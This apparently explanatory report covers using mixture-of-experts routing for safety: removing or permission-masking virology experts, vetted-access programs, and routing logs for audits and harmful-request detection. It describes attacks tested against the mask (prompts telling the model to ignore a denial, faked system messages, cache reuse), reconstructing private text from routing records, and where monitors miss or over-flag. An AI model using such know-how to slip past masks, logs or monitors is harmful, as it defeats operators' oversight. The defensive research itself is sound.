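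MMLU is too coarse to measure the effect of deleting experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min have only 182 biology questions left for testing, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points, and EMO scores only 18 points above chance on MMLU as a whole before any deletion. Prediction loss on virology papers, converted to a compute ratio, would be more sensitive. Measuring the loss on other biology papers as well would show how much ordinary knowledge the deletion removes.

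*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) describes a suitable design for the controls, tested on an ordinary MoE model with 218 billion parameters. The study followed a plan fixed in advance, compared removing the chosen experts with removing matched random sets, and varied the text, the measure and the statistical threshold. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under these checks. For EMO, the team should match the random sets by token traffic and repeat the deletion on the standard model to see whether the document pools made any difference.

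The last step is to delete the virology experts' weights and fine-tune the remaining model, once on unrelated text and once on virology. For a proper baseline, the team would have to train two more models with document pools, one on data that includes virology documents and one on data that doesn't, which it could do at the scale of the 130-billion-token trials. If the model trained on virology relearns it after deletion no faster than the other learns it, the pools have confined the knowledge to experts that a developer can remove.

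## Giving different users access to different experts

Deleting the virology experts takes them away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can instead keep them and use each user's permission level to decide which experts can run for each request. All users then share one stored model. The developer has to set permission levels outside the prompt, because anyone can type that they work at a biosecurity laboratory.

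### From a permission to a mask

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, built and tested such a system. The server first identifies the user from trusted account data and looks up which experts that user may use. It then adds a mask to the router's scores before the layer picks its top k:

$$s'_i = s_i + m_i(u), \qquad m_i(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if user } u \text{ may use expert } i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

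An expert with a score of −∞ gets a weight of exactly zero, regardless of the prompt. A finite penalty would be weaker because an attacker might find wording that raises the expert's score by more than the penalty.

Each request in a batch needs its own mask. In the earlier example with experts A to D, suppose A is restricted. A trusted user's token goes to A and B, while the same token from a user without access to A, processed in the same batch, goes to B and C.

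If the permission is missing or garbled, the server should deny access. Huang and Singh's system accepts only the Boolean value "true" from the trusted service. It treats anything else as a denial, including a number, an empty field or the word "true" stored as text.

The server also has to keep cached results separate for users with different permissions. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and many servers reuse these results for later requests that begin with the same text. In layers after a restricted expert, the stored results include that expert's contribution, so an unauthorized request that reused them would benefit from the expert without running it. Huang and Singh therefore label each cache with the permission and model version, and reject a mismatch before the model runs.

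Finally, the server logs which experts processed each token, so the operator can check that the mask worked. The guarantee still depends on all the software around the model, so an attacker who controls the identity service, the routing code or the cache manager can defeat it.

### Testing the access control and the experts separately

Huang and Singh froze Qwen3-30B-A3B and added 16 private experts to each of its last two layers. They trained only these experts and their routers. The training data was 8,524 examples of tool use, in which a model has to call outside programs correctly. In those two layers, authorized requests can use only the private experts, and all other requests can use only the original ones.

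Three claims about this system are tested separately: private experts never run for unauthorized requests, training changed nothing else in the model, and the private experts improve performance on a stated task. The access control can work perfectly even if the private experts don't improve performance.

The access control test covered 64 scenarios in which, for example, a user told the model to ignore a denial, imitated a system message or tried to reuse an authorized cache. The server had to deny access 96 times, and no private expert ran in any of these cases. Separate probes attached to the experts counted 11,616 token inputs, the same number as the routing log. A correctly coded mask guarantees that private experts don't run when access is denied, so the test mainly shows that these attacks exposed no bug in the surrounding software.

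For the second claim, they compared fingerprints of the original weights before and after training. The fingerprints matched in all three training runs.

The evidence for the third claim is mixed. The table shows the percentage of cases solved. LoRA is an adapter with almost the same number of trained parameters.

| Model and test | Cases | Original experts | Private experts | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
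| Qwen3, ToolMind (source of the training data) | 100 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3, ToolFailBench | 75 | 50.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3, CCTU | 160 | 15.0 | 14.4 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ToolMind | 100 | 9.0 | 36.0 | not tested |

The 5-point gain on ToolMind comes from only five questions and could be chance. The 21.3-point gain on ToolFailBench is much stronger evidence. On CCTU, a sealed test that the researchers opened once, after fixing every setting, the private experts solved 23 cases and the original experts solved 24.

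Blocking authorized users from the original experts also lowers performance. With untrained copies as the private experts, the mask lowered Qwen3's scores to 49.0% on ToolMind and 46.7% on ToolFailBench. Training had to recover this loss before it could produce any gain.

Huang and Singh argue that separate experts are easier to switch off than an adapter. When they disabled the LoRA adapter for denied requests, parts of it still ran 1,225 times, about 0.04% as often as with the adapter on. This may be a flaw in how they disabled the adapter, since software can skip an adapter as completely as an expert, but it shows why an operator should check what ran.

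Comparing answers can't replace that check. On ToolFailBench, 99 of 100 answers to denied requests differed from the original model's stored answers, even though no private expert had run. The two sets came from separate runs, so numerical noise may explain the differences.

The method doesn't remove knowledge from the public model, and Huang and Singh don't claim it does. They warn against marketing a denial as proof that a user cannot get the capability out of the model. The original Qwen3 could already solve more than half of the ToolMind cases. If a developer trained private experts on virology papers, the mask would withhold only what those experts had added. Everything the original model had learned about viruses in pretraining would remain available to everyone. The method therefore needs a public model that already lacks the dangerous knowledge, for example because its developer filtered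 the training data.

### Earlier designs for private data

Researchers first developed this kind of control to protect confidential text. A company might want its coding assistant to learn from all its code without showing an employee anything from projects that person may not see. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, state the requirement as

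$$M_D(a, x) = M_{D'}(a, x) \quad \text{whenever } D \text{ and } D' \text{ agree on the data in } a$$

Here, a is the set of data sources the user may access, x is the request, and M_D is the model trained on dataset D. Changing any data outside a must not change the probability of any answer to x.

They trained one small expert per source and left the rest of the model fixed. An ordinary router would break the rule because it learns from all the data, so its choices could reveal something about restricted sources. Their system instead compares the user's text with a summary vector for each source the user may access, then runs the experts for the three closest sources. If the user names the relevant source, the system can use that instead.

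The researchers tested GPT-2 on 50 Reddit communities and OPT on 79 code repositories. With every source accessible, perplexity on Reddit text was 38% lower than for GPT-2 without the added data. Fine-tuning one model on everything, with no access control, lowered it by 48%, so about a fifth of the gain was lost with access control. On code, the reductions were 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, compared with about 75% without access control. Answers took at most 1.9% longer, but only because three processors ran the three experts in parallel.

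Restricting a subject may require withholding experts on related subjects too. In their experiments, withholding the community or repository that a text came from, while leaving many others accessible, reduced the largest improvement by only 8% on Reddit text and 4% on Python code, because experts for related sources almost made up for the missing one. The system still met its formal requirement, since it used nothing from the restricted source. Similarly, a user without the virology expert might get much of the same help from experts on immunology and genetics.

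Ai2's FlexOlmo lets data owners contribute to a model without handing over their text (Shi, Bhagia et al., 2025). Each owner copies the public model's feed-forward blocks, then trains the copy and its router entry on the private data while keeping everything else frozen. Because all owners train alongside the same frozen blocks, their experts work together when the developer combines them. An owner can later withdraw by having the developer delete the expert and its router entry.

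Shi and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from this separation at equal training compute. FlexOlmo scored 41% higher than the public model on average across 31 tasks, and higher than a standard MoE model trained on all the data together. But running it takes a lot of compute for its size. The largest version uses 54% of its parameters for each token (20 billion of 37 billion), compared with about 6% for DeepSeek-V3. Withdrawal also covers only the owner's dataset, so if a newspaper withdraws its expert, the model may still contain many of the same facts from public web pages.

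### Disabling on a server or deleting before release

When a developer masks experts on its own server, outsiders can't retrain the weights or edit the mask, and the developer can end a customer's access at once. But the developer still stores the complete model, and the mask is software separate from the weights, so a thief who copies the weights can run the restricted experts without the mask. The developer can reduce this risk by storing the restricted experts only on separate servers for trusted customers, but it must then run two systems.

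Before publishing weights, the developer has to delete the restricted experts from the public copy and keep them in a private one, as REX does with its public and full versions. Stealing the public file then gives no access to the restricted experts. However, anyone can fine-tune the public model, and fine-tuning restored much of the removed capability in the REX tests.

The deleted part is also small enough to leak easily. At 16 bits per parameter, Huang and Singh's private experts would fill about 300 megabytes, and one module of the 800-million-parameter GRAM model would fill about 100 megabytes. A stolen module is of little use if the main model is closed, but if the main model is public, everyone who has downloaded it can attach the module, and the developer can't undo the leak. Giving the module to a trusted laboratory to run on its own computers carries the same risk, because the developer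 would rely on the laboratory's security and couldn't take the module back.

### Testing 16 profiles

One training run produces all 16 configurations of the GRAM model that Anthropic describes, but the developer still has to know what each one can do and which requests it refuses. The number of configurations doubles with every added module, so ten modules would give 1,024. Tiwari and colleagues tested 500 of the more than one quadrillion possible access policies for their 50 Reddit communities.

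A recent safety test shows why evaluators can't assume that results for one profile apply to another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one OpenAI model under several safeguard configurations. An early version with the separate biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help evading screening. Every version with full production safeguards refused them, so testing only those versions would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test even without the classifiers. The work took 18 days from first access to final report, including the wait for updated versions.

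Testing 16 profiles need not take 16 times as long as testing one, because much of the preparation is shared. A developer can also skip some combinations. The hardest test of switching off virology is probably the profile with the other three modules on, since they might supply some of the missing knowledge. The developer could therefore test six profiles: four that each have only one subject's module off, one with every module on, and one with every module off.

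This shortcut assumes that adding another module never makes the model worse at virology. That assumption failed for the LoRA adapters in the GRAM study. Refusals are even harder to predict from one profile to the next, so the developer should test them in every profile it offers. It would make sense to offer only the few profiles that customers need.

### Vetted access in late 2026

Developers already give vetted customers more access, but they mainly do it by adjusting safeguards or offering a different version of the model. In Anthropic's main program for cybersecurity, which it expanded in October 2026, approved customers face fewer blocks from classifiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

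| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | Organizations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks on computer systems, exploit development | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organizations | 25 |

Administrators grant access by workspace or role, and a server with masked experts would need similar controls. If an organization using Anthropic's API exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the Specialized tier together. The program requires data retention by default so that Anthropic can look for misuse.

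The same weights can serve both the public and vetted users. Anthropic reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Vetted users get access to Mythos through separate verification programs for cybersecurity and life sciences. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

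OpenAI also uses separate model versions. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that the company offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests, to vetted security experts. In biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and US government partners. Selected institutions can also apply for a less restricted version of OpenAI's services that answers dual-use life science questions in more detail. In its terms for biology research, OpenAI asks customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and controls against insider risk.

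Governments sometimes also decide who gets access. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two whole models offline to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. A removable cybersecurity module might have allowed a narrower response, but only if the module contained the capability that worried the government.

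Where the dangerous knowledge is separable, masking experts could back up the classifiers in these programs against jailbreaks. Developers might then be able to relax classifiers that block harmless requests. Virology is a better candidate than cybersecurity, because the Defense and Red Team tiers differ largely in what customers may do with similar skills. For example, the Defense tier covers checking whether a flaw is exploitable, but developing the exploit requires the Red Team tier. Masking also provides no way to check whether a bank has agreed to a test of its systems.

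A mask also can't control what authorized users do with the answers. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that capabilities could be diverted as one reason for refusing an organization. Approved security firms that provide a managed service may give clients only finished work, such as a report or repaired code, and not the model's raw output. A developer that controlled access by expert would still need rules like these.

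## Using routing records for monitoring and audits

A well-kept routing record is good evidence of which experts ran. Detectors trained on routing can often recognize a text's subject or a harmful request, but there is little sign that they do better than detectors based on other parts of the model. Routing is much weaker evidence of what the user or the model intended.

### Which experts ran

Jin and colleagues showed in their work on router drift that a model's answers aren't enough to determine which experts ran. An auditor needs a log written while the model runs, and that log can be wrong in several ways.

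A log written by the routing code lists the experts that the router chose, but a chosen expert may never have processed the token, for example because it was full or the software had a bug. The operator can check this with independent hooks, which are small pieces of code attached to the experts that count the tokens entering them. In Huang and Singh's access-control system, the hooks' counts matched the log exactly.

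The log also has to identify the model version, because an update can change what an expert does and which tokens reach it. The usual way is to record a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents are altered. The developer signs a list of hashes for the weights and the routing code, and each log entry refers to that list.

Finally, the log has to be complete, because a sample of requests can show roughly how often a restricted expert runs but not that it never ran for a particular customer. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 384 expert choices per token, so even at one byte per choice, and without the weight the router gives each chosen expert, a complete log takes up roughly 100 times as much space as the text.

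A record lists the router's choices without explaining them. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, built a router that keeps part of the explanation. Each router reads the token's vector x and also a small running state s, which the experts never see. Every MoE layer adds a change Δs to that state. At a later layer, the state's contribution to preferring expert a over expert b is then exactly

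$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot s = \sum_{l} (w_a - w_b) \cdot \Delta s_l$$

where w_a and w_b are the router's vectors for reading the state, and l runs over the earlier layers. An auditor can read off how much each layer contributed. In two families of small models, removing the state's influence changed the chosen pair of experts in 87.6% and 69.9% of decisions, so the routers did rely on it. But the sum leaves out the influence of x, and a developer has to build the state into the model during training.

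### What an outsider can check without the weights

An operator that controls the server, the hooks and the log could forge all three. One remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields a program from the machine's owner and signs a statement of what it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which this statement includes hashes of the model's weights and code, so an auditor can confirm which model ran while the weights stay secret.

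*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds a log that accepts new entries but makes any later change or deletion detectable. Using the signed results, a list of approved hashes and the chip maker's certificates, an outsider can check that

- genuine hardware produced the signature,
- the approved model and prompt were loaded,
- nobody changed the input or the output, and
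- the timestamp is earlier than any dispute.

An operator could add a hash of the routing record to the same signed results.

Such a log does not show requests that the operator never recorded. An auditor could look for gaps by sending test requests from ordinary accounts and checking that each one appears in the log. If the server leaves out 1% of requests at random, there is a 95% chance that 300 test requests will include at least one that is missing from the log. The test fails if the operator can recognize the auditor's accounts.

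Someone who holds the weights can rerun a request and compare the routes, but rounding differences between machines normally make this comparison unreliable. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) avoids these differences by running the whole model using only integers and breaking ties between experts by their index. With this method, GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, gave identical results at every layer whether it ran on one machine or was split across three. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the weights to a third party that both sides trust. Karim leaves a guarantee against a dishonest server to future work.

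Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace that third party. In *TensorCommitments* (2026), the server publishes short values that bind it to the model's internal numbers, and a verifier can check claims about those numbers. Producing a proof took 94.7 milliseconds for Mixtral and 148 milliseconds with twice as many active experts, so proving time depends on how many experts run and not only on the model's total size.

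### Recognizing the subject

*Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Avinash, 2026) ran 80 prompts through OLMoE, 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions. It then calculated the share of each layer's selections that went to each expert, which gave 1,024 numbers per prompt. A simple classifier trained on these numbers correctly identified the category of 92.5% of prompts it had not seen, compared with 25% for guessing.

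This task is much easier than distinguishing virology from other biology. The four categories differ in format and vocabulary as well as subject, and routing varies with all three. The study also didn't test a classifier that uses the prompt text, which would probably do at least as well on such distinct categories.

### Detecting harmful requests

In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for harmful requests that combine an image with text. It estimates whether a request is unsafe from a weighted sum of the router's scores for all experts in all MoE layers at the last token of the prompt. For Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, the detector has only 6,145 parameters. The researchers compared it with a probe, a similar classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL in percent.

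| Measure | No detector | Router scores | Probe on internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe requests refused | 3.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Answered: unsafe only in combination | 50.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Answered: unsafe text, safe image | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answered: unsafe image, safe text | 84.5 | 14.5 | 15.5 |
| Answered: both unsafe | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two detectors catch unsafe requests about equally well. The router version refused fewer safe ones, but it used every MoE layer while the probe used only the last, which may explain the difference. In principle, router scores cannot contain information about a request that the internal vectors lack, because the router computes its scores from those vectors. The practical advantage of router scores is that there are few of them and the model already computes them.

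False alarms were more common on Kimi-VL, where the system refused 12% of safe requests, compared with 3% without the detector. The detector also blocked every unsafe request in two collections it had not been trained on. Those collections contained no safe requests, however, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have scored just as well. On a general test of academic questions with images, Kimi-VL's accuracy fell from 43% to 37% with the detector on, which may mean it blocked ordinary questions.

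The detector performs poorly on some kinds of risk when its training data leaves them out. When Yang and colleagues left out examples with an unsafe image and safe text, Qwen3-VL answered 83.4% of such requests, almost as many as with no detector. Leaving out requests whose image and text are unsafe only in combination raised the share of those requests answered from 2% to 32%. Requests with unsafe text remained comparatively easy to detect even when the training data left out their category.

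The signal is spread across many experts rather than confined to a few "harm experts". A detector that used 64 randomly chosen experts per layer, half of the total, wrongly refused 6.2% of safe requests, close to the 5.5% for the full version. An operator therefore doesn't need an expert map to build such a detector. But an ordinary routing record would not be enough to run it, because the detector also needs the scores of the experts that the router rejected.

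### Detecting hallucinations and errors

In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) trained classifiers to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. The classifiers combined six routing signals, such as how evenly the router spreads its weight, with two non-routing signals from the model's vectors and attention. Another language model had checked the training answers against evidence. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

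| Method | Gemma 4 | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Best combined detector | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| HaluNet, which uses no routing signals | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares the texts of several answers | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Evenness of the router's weights alone | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The combined detector clearly beat the method that reads only text, but its lead over HaluNet was small. Because it combines routing signals with other signals, its score doesn't show how much routing contributes. Single routing signals were unreliable, and on Gemma 4 the evenness signal ran opposite to the expected direction. Collecting all the signals and running the detector made generation take about three times as long.

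Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, looked at errors in reasoning. Probes on router scores distinguished correct from wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 in eight of nine MoE models. The researchers then tested whether the models use this information when they judge a step themselves. While a model judged one step, they replaced its router scores with scores recorded on a step from another problem. They measured

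$$D = M(\text{scores from a wrong step}) - M(\text{scores from a correct step})$$

where M is how strongly the model favors the verdict "incorrect" over "correct". The step under judgment is the same in both terms, so D is above zero only if the source of the scores matters.

This design avoids mistaking noise for transferred information. Suppose M is −2 for a correct step and +2 for a wrong one. If swapping scores between the two steps only disrupts the model's output, both values go to 0. Each verdict then moves toward the other step's, as it would if the scores had carried information from one step to the other.

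Replacing the scores in one layer gave no detectable D in any of the nine models, and replacing them in all MoE layers gave a positive D in only one. Replacing the token's vector gave a positive D in eight. Routing therefore correlates with errors but mostly doesn't supply the model with information about them. An auditor who finds an unusual route next to a mistake should not conclude that the route caused it.

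### Recovering the text from the record

Routing records contain enough information to reconstruct private text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recorded the experts that gpt-oss-20b chose for 100 million tokens of web text and trained a second model to reconstruct the text from those choices. On new passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler model that processed one token at a time recovered 63.1%. Neither reconstruction model used the router's weights or scores.

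This works because the routing record can hold more than enough information to identify each token. For each token, each layer of gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 experts, which it can do in 35,960 ways, so one layer's choice carries up to 15.1 bits of information. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits. The record covers 24 layers, so it has ample capacity even though the choices overlap heavily between layers.

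The attack needs example pairs of text and routes from the same kind of model, which anyone can produce for an open-weight model. Nuriyev and Kulp tested it with all 24 layers visible and have not established how well it works on long documents. Replacing some of the recorded experts with random ones made recovery less accurate but did not prevent it. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting routing records as carefully as the text itself.

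An operator that deletes customers' prompts for privacy but keeps the routing records may therefore have deleted very little information. Giving an outside auditor the raw records is close to sharing the conversations themselves. The operator could publish only a hash of each record and show the auditor selected records under the rules that apply to customer text.

### Topic and intent

*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that routing changes far more with the topic of a request than with its safety intent. The results on harmful images and text suggest that trained detectors can still pick up small differences. But if the safe and unsafe examples cover different subjects, the detectors may be partly learning to recognize topic. A stricter test would use pairs of requests on the same subject that differ only in purpose.

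Even a perfect reading of the request would not always reveal what the user intends. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker send identical questions, the model routes them the same way, apart from numerical noise. The operator can tell the two users apart only with other information, such as a verified account or earlier requests. The model's intent is no easier to establish. A hallucination detector cannot show that a model was trying to deceive, because a false answer may be a mistake.

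Wang and colleagues, who developed EMO, the model whose training groups experts by subject, suggest checking instead whether the active experts match the question. A mathematics answer would deserve a closer look if the model strongly activated experts for creative writing or low-quality web text while producing it. They present this as a future direction and report no test of it, and none of the detectors described above works this way.

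A test would need a measure of mismatch, such as the share of router weight that goes to experts outside the expected subject, and a count of false alarms on harmless prompts that mix subjects. For example, a mathematics problem told as a story would legitimately activate both mathematics and fiction experts. The method would miss an undisguised request for dangerous virology, because the operator would expect that request to activate the virology experts.

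### How many flags are correct

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 95% of bad requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million requests then include 100 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The share of flags that are correct is

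$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

or about 1 in 106. With the rates that Yang and colleagues measured on Qwen3-VL, about 96% of unsafe requests stopped and 5.5% of safe ones refused, it would be about 1 in 575.

For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests. Confirming a false-alarm rate this low takes a large test, because even zero false alarms in 1,000 harmless requests would show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

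A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if a flag only triggers a second check. In the example, the operator would send about 1% of its traffic to a slower classifier. If that classifier had the same error rates as the monitor and made its mistakes independently, about 90 bad requests and 100 harmless ones would remain, so nearly half of the final flags would be correct. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a routing detector and a text classifier both depend on the same words. The operator should measure how often both wrongly flag the same request before relying on the combination.
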